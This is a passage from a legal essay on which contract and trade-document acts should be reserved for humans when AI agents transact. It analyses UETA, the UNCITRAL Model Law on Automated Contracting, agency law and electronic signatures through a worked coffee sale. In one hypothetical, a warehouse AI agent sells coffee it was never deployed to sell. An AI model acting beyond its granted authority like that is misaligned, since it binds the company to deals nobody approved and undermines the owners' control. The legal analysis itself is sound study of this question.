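# Which legally constitutive acts should be reserved for humans when AI agents run transactions

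## What a legally constitutive act is, and what it means to reserve one for humans

A legally constitutive act is an act that itself creates, transfers, changes or ends a legal right. For example, accepting an offer to buy goods obliges one side to deliver them and the other to pay. International trade depends on such acts. A shipping company issues a bill of lading, the document whose holder can collect a cargo. A bank opens a letter of credit, its own promise to pay a seller who delivers the right documents. Companies have always performed these acts through people. Some now also use AI agents, meaning software that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. The word "agent" here implies no legal status.

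Reserving one of these acts for humans means requiring that a human perform it or make the decision to perform it. Trade practice has not yet made it necessary to decide whether any should be reserved. According to Trade Finance Global's *The precipice of agentic commerce* (2026), the publicly known trials of AI agents that buy and pay are largely consumer services, and financing by AI agents is at an even earlier stage. But banks and commodity traders already use AI on trade documents, very close to the point where rights change.

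### Acts that change rights, and the work around them

Most of the work in a sale changes nobody's rights. Someone studies the market and recommends a price, someone types up the contract, and warehouse staff count the bags and log the total. A mistake in this advising, preparing or recording is usually easy to fix if somebody catches it before the next constitutive act. The parties can discard a draft contract with the wrong price, but once both have signed, the one that made the mistake needs the other's agreement, or a court, to get out of the contract.

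The line between preparing a legally constitutive act and performing one is not always clear. An offer looks like preparation, since no contract exists yet, but it lets the recipient create one by accepting. Under the French Civil Code, as translated by Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker in *The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations*, a message is an offer if it contains the essential elements of the contract and expresses a will to be bound. Otherwise it is only an invitation to negotiate. Someone who withdraws an offer before its stated period ends is liable for the resulting harm, but not for the profit the other side expected from the contract. So an AI agent that sends out prices may be preparing or performing such an act, depending on what it puts in the message.

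Recording an act can similarly be part of performing it. A signed contract binds the parties when they conclude it, and in court three years later the document serves only as proof of what happened. But for some acts, entry in a register is part of what makes them effective. Schmidt (2012), in *Juridical Act*, gives the land register as an example. Software that writes to such a register therefore helps make the act effective.

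Legal theorists call the ability to perform a constitutive act a legal power. They usually start from the work of Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century American jurist whose analysis of rights is the most widely followed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*. *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* (Kramer 2023) summarises a Hohfeldian power as an ability to change legal relationships through some course of conduct. Anyone exposed to the change has a "liability", even if the change would benefit them, as when a rich cousin might give them a gift. The definition is so wide that even a thief exercises a power, because by stealing he makes himself liable to arrest.

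In "The Variety of Laws", a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the rules on contracts, wills and marriages as facilities that people can use to bring about a legal result if they want one. Someone who makes a will without the witnesses that the Wills Act 1837 requires commits no offence, but the will is void. Kramer thinks Hart overstated the contrast between invalidity and punishment, since lawmakers sometimes make acts void to discourage them. For example, they deny effect to contracts with very young people partly to deter others from exploiting them. A legislator reserving an act for humans could likewise make the act void when an AI agent performs it, or could forbid and penalise it but leave it legally valid.

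Kramer also sets out a definition by Visa Kurki that makes the narrower idea exact. An act is an "act-in-the-law" if it meets two conditions:

- the person performs it with the intention of bringing about a certain legal consequence;
- the fact that they performed it for that purpose is one of the conditions that together suffice for the consequence.

The thief fails this test, because the police may arrest him whether or not he wanted that.

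Lawyers in the civil law countries of continental Europe use much the same concept, called the juridical act (*Rechtsgeschäft* in German). Schmidt describes its core as a declaration by one or more parties intended to create a legal effect. His examples include contracts, conveyances and the one-sided notice that terminates a contract. The French code defines juridical acts similarly and distinguishes them from "juridically significant facts", which are behaviour or events to which legislation attaches consequences.

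"Constitutive act" is slightly wider than "juridical act". Schmidt points out that a demand for payment is not a juridical act in German law, because it puts the debtor in default whether or not the creditor meant it to. Making the demand still changes the debtor's legal position, and an AI agent can send one, so it counts as constitutive. Theft and breach of contract also change legal positions, but no one proposes reserving them for humans.

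All the narrower definitions rely on intention, which makes them difficult to apply to software. The law has to treat an AI agent's output as the act of a particular person or company before that output can be anyone's declaration. Lawyers call this step attribution.

### How a bill of lading works

A bill of lading is a document that a carrier issues for goods it has received, usually once they are on board the ship. In *The electronic bill of lading and the architecture of trust*, Guy lists its three functions: it is a receipt for the goods, evidence of the contract of carriage, and a document of title, which entitles its lawful holder to the cargo. The last function makes the document itself valuable. In law, whoever possesses the bill counts as possessing the goods, even while they are aboard a distant ship.

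A trader can therefore sell a cargo at sea, or pledge it to a bank, by passing on a piece of paper. If the bill is negotiable and names a holder, that holder endorses it (signs it over to the next holder) and hands it over. In *Getting the Paper out of International Trade and Finance*, a speech by one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, Vos (2026) explained that the document embodied the obligation to deliver, so handing it over was enough to give the new holder a right to the goods. But nobody can release the cargo without the original, and cloudmagazin (2026) describes containers waiting in port because their documents are still on the way.

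Carriers issue some 45 million bills of lading a year, by Vos's figures, and the electronic share has grown from roughly 1% in 2021 to roughly 11% in 2026. An electronic bill is one kind of electronic transferable record. ASEAN's *Electronic Transferable Records* (2026) defines these as digital equivalents of paper transferable documents, with the same legal functions. Control, the exclusive power to use and transfer the record, replaces possession. Guy reports that in June 2026 five providers of electronic bills adopted a common framework that lets a bill move between their platforms. The shift from paper matters for AI agents because software can send an instruction to a platform but cannot hand over a sheet of paper.

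### How a letter of credit works

The exporter does not want to ship before the money is safe. The buyer does not want to pay before the goods are on their way. A letter of credit deals with this by putting a bank between them, and it runs as follows:

1. The buyer asks its bank to issue the credit, and agrees to reimburse the bank for what it pays.
2. The bank undertakes to pay the exporter against documents that match stated terms. These usually include an invoice and the bill of lading.
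3. The exporter ships the goods, collects the documents and delivers them to the bank. This is the presentation.
4. The bank compares the documents with the terms, and pays or refuses.
5. If the bank pays, the buyer reimburses it and receives the bill of lading, and with it the right to collect the goods.

The bank never looks at the goods, so a defect in the paperwork can leave an exporter unpaid even if the coffee is perfect. If the documents are in order, the exporter can normally insist on payment even when the buyer complains about quality. Paperwork defects are common. cloudmagazin mentions misspelled company names, dates outside the permitted window and missing signatures, and says each can cause days of delay.

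Documents can also be presented electronically. ICE Digital Trade's *Digital Trade Insights Q4 2025* describes a live transaction, completed at the end of December 2025, in which documents went from one platform to another under a letter of credit that used the eUCP, the industry rules for electronic presentation.

### The coffee sale

Suppose an exporter sells 400 bags of coffee at $400 a bag, $160,000 in all. The carrier ships them on 22 May 2026, and the buyer pays by letter of credit. To keep the cast small there is a single bank, the one that issues the credit; real sales often involve another bank in the exporter's country. Exporter, carrier, bank and buyer each use an AI agent. If everything goes to plan, the constitutive acts come in this order:

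| | Act | Who performs it | Whose rights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offering 400 bags at $400 | Exporter | The buyer can now conclude the sale by accepting |
| 2 | Accepting the offer | Buyer | The exporter gains a claim to the price, the buyer a claim to the coffee |
| 3 | Agreeing the terms of the credit | Buyer and bank | The buyer can require the bank to open the credit; the bank gains a claim to reimbursement if it pays |
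| 4 | Opening the letter of credit | Bank | The exporter gains a right to $160,000 from the bank, provided the documents match |
| 5 | Issuing the bill of lading | Carrier | The exporter, as holder, gains the right to collect the coffee from the carrier |
| 6 | Endorsing the bill and handing it over | Exporter | The right to collect the coffee passes from exporter to bank |
| 7 | Presenting the documents | Exporter | The exporter can now require the bank to examine them |
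| 8 | Accepting the documents | Bank | The exporter's right to payment no longer depends on the documents |
| 9 | Paying | Bank | The exporter's claim ends, and the bank can claim reimbursement from the buyer |
| 10 | Endorsing the bill and handing it over | Bank | The right to collect the coffee passes from bank to buyer |
| 11 | Exchanging the bill for the coffee | Buyer and carrier | The buyer's claim to delivery ends |

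Acts 6 and 7 happen in one delivery, but one transfers the right to the coffee and the other starts the bank's examination. At act 8 the bank might instead refuse the documents, and the exporter would then have to correct them or seek payment from the buyer. Two further acts are possible. The parties may amend the credit, for instance to allow a later shipping date, and the buyer may send a notice rejecting the coffee if it is not what the exporter promised.

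The acts differ in how far their effects reach. The acceptance binds two companies that have chosen to deal with each other. The bill of lading goes on to a bank and a buyer who did not see the cargo loaded and have to rely on the document. If it lists 400 bags but the carrier loaded 390, the exporter may collect the full $160,000 before anyone opens the container.

### Drafting, deciding and performing

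An AI agent can take part in any of these acts in three ways. For a bill of lading, the carrier's agent may draft the document, filling in the particulars from the booking and the loading records. It may decide that the bill should be issued now and with these terms. Or it may perform the act by sending the instruction that creates the electronic bill. One agent may do all three within a second, which is a good reason to distinguish them explicitly.

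PYMNTS's *AI Agent Cuts Centalion’s Trade Finance Amendment Time 80%* (2026) describes an AI agent that prepares trade finance instruments from plain-language instructions at Centalion, the Geneva commodity trader formerly known as Gunvor. A treasury employee must still approve each transaction. Centalion reports that, even with this step, processing time fell by about 55% for new instruments and about 80% for amendments, though its figures cover only the first credit facility where it used the agent.

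Document checking at HSBC is harder to classify, because checking sounds like advice but can determine whether a bank pays. *HSBC goes proprietary on AI trade doc checking* (Atkins, 2026) describes a system, already used in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and the UK, in which AI handles the high-volume, repetitive work and specialists deal with exceptions. Suppose the bank in the coffee sale used such a system and paid without further review whenever the software found no discrepancy. The software would then have decided that the exporter gets $160,000, and the specialists would decide only the cases it passed to them.

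Deciding on an act and performing it can also be separate. A manager can approve the transfer of a bill of lading and leave software to carry it out an hour later. Conversely, a clerk who signs whatever appears on the screen performs the act without any human having judged whether it should be done. A rule that reserved only performance for humans would allow this.

### Four strengths of rule

Rules can require more or less human involvement. It helps to distinguish four levels, again using the carrier's bill of lading as the example.

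If an act is not reserved for humans, the carrier may let its AI agent decide whether to perform it and carry it out, on whatever terms the carrier likes. The carrier will probably set some limits out of prudence, but no rule requires it to.

A standing mandate is permission given in advance for an AI agent to perform acts of a stated kind within stated limits. The carrier's mandate might cover bagged coffee on one route, in consignments worth up to $200,000. Where a rule requires such a mandate, a person must choose the kind of act and the limits, but nobody has to consider the 400 bags specifically. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, has discussed the design of "Agent Mandate Credentials" for payments. An AI agent could use these to prove cryptographically who it acts for and what authority it has.

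Human approval means that a person decides to let one particular act, or a defined batch of acts, take effect. Centalion works this way by choice. The acts in a batch must already exist when the person decides; otherwise the approval is a standing mandate. A manager who looks over thirty finished bills for one sailing and releases them together has approved thirty acts. If the same manager releases whatever bills the agent will produce tomorrow, that is a standing mandate, even if the software labels it an approval.

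The strictest setting is personal performance, which requires a human to carry out the act, for example by signing the bill. Clicking to have the software sign it is not enough. The carrier's AI agent could still draft every word of the bill.

Contracting parties, as well as legislatures, can reserve acts for humans. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Human Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Agency*, proposes the name "intuitu homini contracts" for agreements in which the parties limit the use of automated systems in forming or performing their contracts. They might rule out such systems, or agree that a system's action takes effect only after human review. The exporter and the buyer could, for instance, require a named person on each side to approve any change in the price of the coffee. That works well enough between the two of them, but is much less effective for a document like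 the bill of lading, which passes to people who never saw the agreement.

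## How the law treats an AI agent's act as the act of a person

An AI agent cannot owe money or deliver goods, so a sale arranged by two agents depends on the law treating their acts as those of the companies using them. Electronic commerce statutes have addressed this since the 1990s, usually by treating whatever the software sends as the act of whoever uses it.

Lawyers disagree more about why the law treats an AI agent's act as a person's than about whether it does. Many regard the software as its user's tool, like a fax machine. Others would treat it as a legal agent, like an employee with authority to sell. In an ordinary sale, the same company is bound under both views, but the results can differ when the software exceeds its instructions or when a law requires somebody to act in person.

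### The American statutes

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model statute issued by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws in 1999 and enacted by almost every US state. It was meant to remove obstacles to electronic dealing and otherwise leave contract law unchanged.

Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records, without review or action by an individual. The drafters had in mind systems such as a bookseller's website or a carmaker's computer that orders parts when inventory data fall within set limits. An AI agent that negotiates coffee sales also fits the definition, because nobody reviews its messages before they go out.

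Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". This sounds circular, and most of the content is in the official comment, which counts both what a person's human agents do and what their electronic agents do as the person's own acts. The comment has three examples. Someone types their own name on an emailed purchase order; an employee with authority types the employer's name on one; and a computer, programmed to reorder goods on certain inventory data, issues an order that includes its owner's name. In all three cases both the order and the signature belong to the person, as they would on paper. (A signature also requires an intent to sign, which raises difficulties of its own.)

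Attribution still needs proof. If the exporter denies that an offer came from its system, the buyer can use any kind of evidence to show that it did, including evidence that a security procedure, such as an encryption key or a confirming phone call, worked. The exporter can reply with evidence of forgery.

Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent and an individual can form one too. According to the comment, the intention a contract needs "flows from the programing and use of the machine". This means the company formed its intention when it set the software up and put it to work, even though no human intended anything at the moment of agreement.

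That is convincing for the carmaker, whose staff chose the stock level that triggers an order. It is less convincing for an AI agent told to get a good price for 400 bags that settles on $396 with payment in 45 days, because nobody programmed those terms. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws foresaw something like this in 1999. Its comment on section 2 describes the electronic agent as a tool with no volition of its own, working within preset programming. But the comment adds that programs might come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" within the useful life of the Act, and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent "accordingly". It quotes a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison on computers that learn from experience and devise new instructions.

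The comment does not explain what "accordingly" would involve, and official comments guide courts but do not bind them. The simplest reading is that such programs remain electronic agents and that the intention comes from the company's use of them more than from their programming. A company that lets software choose the terms has decided to accept those terms, at least within some range. The width of that range matters when the software does something absurd.

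UETA also has a limited scope. Section 3 excludes most of the Uniform Commercial Code, the main US statute on commercial law, but keeps sales and leases. UETA therefore covers the offer and acceptance in the coffee sale but not the letter of credit, and it covers documents like the bill of lading only through a narrow provision on transferable records. The drafters left out letters of credit because a recent revision of the Code had already dealt with electronic practice. They left out cheques and funds transfers because those systems involve many people beyond the two parties to a contract, whereas they thought sales mostly concern the buyer and the seller.

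The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN) prohibits denying legal effect to a contract in interstate or foreign commerce solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. E-SIGN provides no test for attribution and leaves that question to other law, such as section 9 of UETA or the common law.

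### The UN Model Law on Automated Contracting

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model statutes that states can copy into their own law. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting by consensus in July 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. The law covers "automated systems", including non-deterministic ones, which may produce different outputs from the same input. This definition includes AI, although the drafters deliberately avoided the term "AI". They also avoided "autonomous", which might have implied that software has a will.

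A 2005 UN convention recognised contracts that machines form. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that the earlier UN texts do not adequately address AI's autonomy. They also rest on the assumption that each party programs or operates its own system, or has someone do so on its behalf. Many traders now rent software from outside firms and have little control over how it works.

No state appears to have enacted the new Model Law yet. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of 1 September lists enactments of eleven other model laws but has no column for this one, which is suggestive but not proof. A May 2026 amending act in the Government Gazette of Mauritius (2026) recognises contracts formed through "automated message systems", but the 2005 convention uses the same term, so the amendment may draw more on that older text. Commonwealth members may also come to adopt the Model Law through the template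 digital trade law that the Commonwealth adopted in September 2025, which is meant to help them adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, including this one, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. For now, the Model Law is better evidence of what trade lawyers could agree on than of what a court would apply.

Article 5 serves a similar purpose to section 14 of UETA. A contract is not invalid solely because no natural person reviewed or intervened in its formation. The same rule applies to individual actions in forming or performing a contract, and UNCITRAL interprets "actions" broadly to include demands, notices, changes to the contract and its termination. Article 5 would therefore cover a notice rejecting the coffee as well as the original offer.

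Article 7 is the attribution rule. It works in this order:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, for instance in a framework contract or the rules of a trading platform, that procedure decides.
2. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. Nobody can defeat attribution solely by showing that the outcome was unexpected.
4. The legal consequences of attribution depend on other law.

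The second rule requires identifying the user, which can be hard when a software company runs the system and a trader rents it. UNCITRAL recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action. The factors are who deployed the system, who controls its operating parameters and the action, who benefits, the nature and purpose of the contract, and the usual practice in the trade or between the parties. The user does not need to know what the system did in that case.

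In the coffee sale, these factors all favour attributing the offer to the exporter, which chose to deploy the agent, sets the price limits and receives the $160,000. This is so even if a software company designed the agent and runs it on its own servers. The exporter may still have a claim against the software company if the agent malfunctions, and the Model Law does not affect that claim. Article 7 does not displace agency law either. If the exporter sells on behalf of a growers' cooperative, article 7 attributes the offer to the exporter, and agency law determines whether the offer binds the cooperative.

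Attribution is different from liability. If the agent wrongly tells the buyer that the coffee is organic, attribution makes this the exporter's statement. Whether the exporter must pay damages depends on the law of misrepresentation, where it may matter whether anyone was careless or knew that the statement was false. The drafters considered a rule on how to establish a company's state of mind when software acts for it, but left the matter to judges.

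Under Article 10, a party that fails to comply with a legal rule cannot escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system. If the exporter's agent skips a required licence and the goods ship without it, the exporter is in the same position as if an employee had skipped that step. An earlier proposal would have required a system's operator to ensure that the system complied with the law. The drafters preferred a rule for the contracting parties, since the operator may be an outside firm.

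### An offer at $4 a bag

The exporter's agent now mistakenly offers the coffee at $4 a bag instead of $400, so 400 bags would cost $1,600. The buyer's agent accepts within a second. No person on either side has seen the price.

The parties have not agreed on a procedure for attribution, so under article 7 the offer is attributed to the exporter, which uses the agent to sell coffee. This holds even if the exporter never expected the agent to offer at $4, because unexpectedness alone does not defeat attribution. Under article 5, the absence of a human does not invalidate the contract either. Under these two articles alone, the exporter has sold its coffee for one percent of the price.

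By default, a company that uses software bears the risk of its output. Article 8 makes an exception: the other party may not rely on an action if two conditions are both met. The article is optional because some delegations thought it unnecessary and feared that it might interfere with national contract law.

The first condition is that the exporter could not reasonably have expected the action. This is an objective test, so the exporter's own surprise is not enough. The exporter can point out that the agent had always quoted near the market price, and that nobody in the trade sells sound coffee at $4 a bag. The second condition is that the buyer knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the exporter did not expect the action. No human at the buyer knew, but what the buyer could be expected to have known is also an objective test, and a reasonable coffee trader who received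 that offer would have realised that something had gone wrong. The buyer therefore cannot insist on the sale.

That does not give the exporter a sale at $400, because nobody agreed to that price. Only the buyer loses the right to rely on the offer, so the exporter could apparently still hold the buyer to $4.

Where a country has not enacted article 8, attribution works in the same way, but the exporter must rely on the national law of mistake. UETA's special rule for errors gives a right to withdraw only to individuals who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. For errors made by the program itself, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws refers to the general law of mistake. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US law, a party can escape a contract based on its own serious mistake if it does not bear the risk of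 that mistake and the other side had reason to know of it. At $4 a bag, the exporter would probably succeed.

The argument is less straightforward than under article 8. A mistake in this sense is a false belief about existing facts, not a wrong prediction. The buyer could say that the exporter only made a wrong prediction, that its software would price sensibly. The exporter would answer that when the contract was made, it falsely believed its current offers stood at $400. In countries where a mistake counts only if the other side actually knew of it, a court would also have to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs deal with each other, as the Singapore courts did in *Quoine v B2C2*.

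Small changes to the facts can change the result:

| What happened | With article 8 | Without article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent offers at $4 for the first time | The buyer cannot rely on the offer | The exporter probably escapes under the law of mistake |
| The agent had offered at $4 twice last month, and the exporter kept using it | The exporter probably has to sell at $4, since it could have expected a repeat | A court may find that the exporter took the risk |
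| The agent offers at $360, below a private limit of $380 | The sale stands, since the buyer had no reason to suspect anything | The sale stands |

Interference by a hacker can also count as an unexpected action under article 8. But the exporter must still show that the buyer should have noticed, which is easy at $4 and nearly impossible at $360. The exporter therefore probably cannot undo the smaller error, which a human approving a hundred offers a day might also miss.

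### Tool or agent

Agency law governs people who act for others. A principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent's acts within its authority bind the principal.

Deborah DeMott, sole reporter for the American Law Institute's restatement of US agency law, denies that an AI agent can be an agent in the legal sense. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026), which reviews DeMott's *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), sets out the argument. Agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, in which the agent owes duties of loyalty to the principal and may have to compensate the principal or third parties for losses. An AI agent is not a person, cannot consent and has no assets. For DeMott it is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and its ability to work unsupervised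 makes no legal difference.

Adrian McCullagh draws the same conclusion from the law of the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States. He calls "AI agent" a technological label and not an accurate legal description, in the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026).

Other scholars would adapt agency law to cover AI agents. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued for treating such programs as the legal agents of the companies that use them. In *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), Lauren Scholz proposed that courts treat opaque algorithms that form contracts as constructive agents. A constructive agent counts as an agent for that purpose even though it lacks the usual qualifications.

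Agency law can also be used more modestly, as a list of problems to look for. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses it this way, together with the economics of principals and agents. Desai and Riedl (2026) apply agency law's concerns to software and find that ordinary engineering already addresses several of them, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. Neither approach requires deciding that software is legally an agent.

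The tool view is clearly the better description of current law. The UETA comment calls the electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it, and the Model Law's guide also treats automated systems as tools without independent will or legal personality. Legislation could change this because, as Mik points out, legal capacity comes from a legislator's decision and not from technical complexity. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reported in July that Delaware was proposing a new corporate entity designed for AI agents. An entity with legal personality could consent, owe duties and hold assets, which would answer most of DeMott's objections. However, the agent in law would then be the entity and not the software inside it.

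The tool view has a more practical weakness. It compares AI agents to ordinary tools, which do not go beyond their instructions. Agency law has centuries of rules for human agents who do.

### Apparent authority

When a human agent exceeds their instructions, the principal may still have to honour the deal because of apparent authority. Suppose an exporter privately forbids its sales manager to sell below $380, and the manager sells at $360. The sale binds the exporter if its own conduct, such as giving the manager that title, led the buyer reasonably to believe that the manager could agree to that price.

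DeMott does not think an AI agent can have authority in the full sense, but suggests that apparent authority could help establish liability when a company holds out a "non-person tool" in its dealings with others. A buyer cannot check the software's instructions, and the doctrine would protect the buyer if the company later claimed that the software had exceeded them.

Mik objects that apparent authority requires the third party to perceive two entities, a principal and someone who seems to act for it. A customer dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably does not distinguish between the bot and Amazon. The doctrine is even harder to apply if the customer cannot see the software, or if the third party is also an AI agent. Mik adds that the doctrine may be redundant, because a company is responsible for its tools anyway.

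*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) supports this objection. The chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea, treated the chatbot as part of the website and ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

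The case shows that a company can expect little sympathy when it disowns its software, but it is weak authority on contracts. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal also based its decision on negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its chatbot, so it did not have to decide whether a chatbot can conclude a contract.

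DeMott could reply that perceptions depend on the setting. In a trade negotiation, the exporter might introduce its AI agent by name, announce that it may sell up to 500 bags, and give it a credential like those GLEIF has discussed for payments. A buyer who reads this has the exporter's own statement of what the AI agent may do on its behalf, which is close to the classic case. If the buyer also uses an AI agent, the relevant belief could be the one the buyer's staff formed when they connected the two systems.

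This reply deals with the first objection better than with the second. If the exporter's agent sells at $360, the tool view binds the exporter without any inquiry into appearances. But authority can also protect the exporter. If the exporter has told buyers that any price below $380 needs a director's confirmation, a buyer cannot reasonably believe that the agent may agree to $360 alone. The tool view can probably reach the same result, but only by interpreting the offer as provisional or by applying article 8.

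The two views differ more clearly when software does a kind of act that nobody deployed it for. Suppose the exporter uses a separate AI agent to run its warehouse, and the agent finds an old lot of coffee taking up space and sells it to a trader by email. A human warehouse clerk who did this would not normally bind the exporter, because the clerk would have neither actual nor apparent authority to sell. On the tool view, the answer is uncertain. Article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose", and the exporter did not use this one for selling. But nobody else has a stronger link to the sale, and the exporter cannot avoid attribution just because the sale was unexpected. A court might well attribute the sale to the exporter and then apply article 8 or the law of mistake.

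Treating software as a tool can bind a company to more than agency law would, because it lacks the limit that the concept of authority supplies. This is probably the best argument for borrowing from agency law.

### Ratification, sub-delegation and written authority

A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards (ratification). The act then binds the principal as if they had authorised it from the start. If the warehouse agent were an agent in law, the exporter could wait to see how coffee prices moved and ratify the sale only if it turned out well, unless the trader withdrew first. If the agent is a tool and the sale was already the exporter's act, the exporter has nothing to ratify and doesn't have this option.

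If a rule reserved an act for humans, someone would have to decide whether a person could ratify an AI agent's act, curing the defect by approving it afterward. Agency law already has a model for ratification. The tool view has none, so a legislator who wanted late approval to count would need to provide for it.

The label also affects what human agents may do with AI. An agent normally needs the principal's consent to delegate its task, except for routine or mechanical parts. Suppose the growers' cooperative appoints a broker to sell its coffee, and the broker leaves all the negotiating to an AI agent. If the AI agent counts as a subagent, the broker needed the growers' consent. If it counts as a tool, the broker has delegated nothing, and growers who chose the broker for its judgement would have to argue that it broke its duty of care or that their agreement required it to use that judgement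 itself.

The choice of theory also matters where a statute requires an agent to have written authority. Under section 53 of England's Law of Property Act 1925, a person who creates or disposes of an interest in land must sign in writing, or have an agent sign whom they have authorised in writing. An AI agent that counted as an agent in law would need this authorisation, and a court might have to decide whether a configuration file qualifies. On the tool view, the owner has signed personally, so no authorisation is needed. The tool view sounds more restrictive about AI, but here it removes the safeguard of written authority. The coffee sale would not be affected, because a seller's agent does not normally need written authority to make a contract to sell goods.

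The agency view could burden companies more in one respect. The law normally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, and an AI agent can process far more information than any employee.

### Acts that nobody may delegate

Agency law already recognises non-delegable acts, which a principal must perform personally. If an agent performs one, the law does not treat it as the principal's act. For example, a witness cannot send a representative to swear an affidavit.

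When the law forbids a person to delegate an act, such as swearing an oath, the purpose of the rule decides whether an AI agent may perform it. An oath is supposed to commit the conscience of the person who swears it, and a program that composes and submits the statement defeats that purpose, whether the law calls the program an agent or a tool. Taken literally, the agent label would rule out the program's oath because the principal may not delegate the act, while the tool label would allow it, because a person who uses a tool acts personally, as someone who signs with a pen does. A witness could then swear an oath just by starting a program, which no court would accept.

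UETA's provision on notaries and oaths likewise allows electronic records and signatures but keeps the requirement that a human act. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gives the example of a buyer who sends the seller a sworn statement about defective products. The statement may be electronic, and the buyer and a court clerk may both sign it electronically, but the clerk must still administer the oath in the same room as the buyer.

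Attribution in general is likewise separate from any requirement that a human be involved. Suppose a statute required a person to approve any notice terminating a contract for the sale of goods, and the buyer's AI agent sent such a notice without approval. Under article 7, the notice would be the buyer's act. Article 5 would not make it valid, because it removes only the objection that no human was involved and leaves other laws and contractual requirements in place. Article 10 would prevent the buyer from blaming the software for the failure to comply with the statute. These articles determine whose notice it is and who bears the consequences if it is defective, but whether it needed human approval depends on the other statute.

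Most commercial law does not require a person to make an offer or send a notice, because legislators seldom had to specify this when nobody else could do it. Companies are not human, but they have always needed humans to act for them. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces, traces this back two thousand years, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, all of which had human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. Attribution rules now allow these acts to take effect without a person performing them. The rules apply equally to acts where a person's judgement protected someone and acts where a person was involved only because there was no alternative.

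## When a signature must be a human's

Attribution makes an AI agent's message the act of the company that uses the agent. Some acts also need a signature, but American law usually does not require a human to sign. A company can sign through software if somebody meant the mark to count as a signature, and the English cases suggest the same. EU law reserves the word "signature" for humans and gives companies a separate instrument, the electronic seal. A few acts, such as making a will, need a particular human regardless of the technology.

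English law does not require a signature on a sale of coffee. In most US states, however, a court will generally not enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more unless the party resisting it has signed something in writing. If such a law governs the coffee sale and both sides leave the contract to AI agents, the exporter's claim to $160,000 may depend on whether software can sign.

### The parts of a signature

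Under UETA, an electronic signature requires a "sound, symbol, or process", a link between it and a record, a person who executes or adopts it, and that person's "intent to sign the record".

Almost anything can be the mark used to sign. The official comment by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws mentions a voice on an answering machine, a firm's name on a fax and a click on "I agree". Towle's *E-Signatures* (2001) cites a New Jersey decision in which an account number on the back of a cheque was enough to endorse it.

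Software can easily link a signature to the record being signed. On paper, the signature is usually on the same sheet as the text or on a slip attached to it. An electronic signature needs another kind of link, and cryptography can provide one that also reveals any later change to the text.

UETA's definition of "person" includes corporations and other legal entities, so the signer need not be human. The exporter can be the signer, but its AI agent cannot, because it is neither an individual nor a legal entity.

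Intent is the difficult part. Towle gives the example of someone who writes an X on a contract, which is a signature if they adopt it because they cannot manage a full one, but not if they are only marking where the signature should go. The UETA comment makes a similar point about cryptographic keys, which people can use either to sign a document or only to access a system. An AI agent that uses the exporter's key to log in to a trading platform has not signed anything, even if the computation is the same as for a signature.

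Lawyers expect signatures to serve several purposes. Towle reproduces a list from a Dutch study that includes identifying the signer, showing that nobody has altered the document, declaring an intention to be bound, indicating that the signer knows the contents, and protecting the signer against undue haste. Software can identify a company and show that a document is unaltered at least as well as a pen can. But a signature that software applies in a fraction of a second makes nobody pause, and it is no evidence that anyone has read the document. It can still be valid in American law because, as Towle explains, a signature may serve only some of these purposes, depending on what the signer intended.

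### Names that software inserts

Courts dealt with automatic marks long before AI agents. In *Parma Tile*, a 1996 New York case that Towle describes, the court rejected a creditor's argument that a faxed guarantee was signed because the sender's name was printed across the top. Fax machines put such a heading on every page they send, so the heading did not show that anyone meant to sign the guarantee.

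The English High Court reached the same result for email in *Mehta v J Pereira Fernandes* (2006). Nilesh Mehta was a director of a company that owed money to a bedmaker. According to the law firm CMS, he asked a member of staff to email the bedmaker's solicitors an offer to guarantee the debt personally. Under the Statute of Frauds 1677, a guarantee is enforceable only if the guarantor, or someone acting for them, has signed a written record of it. The text of the email didn't include Mehta's name, so the bedmaker relied on his email address, which the email system had added at the top, as his signature.

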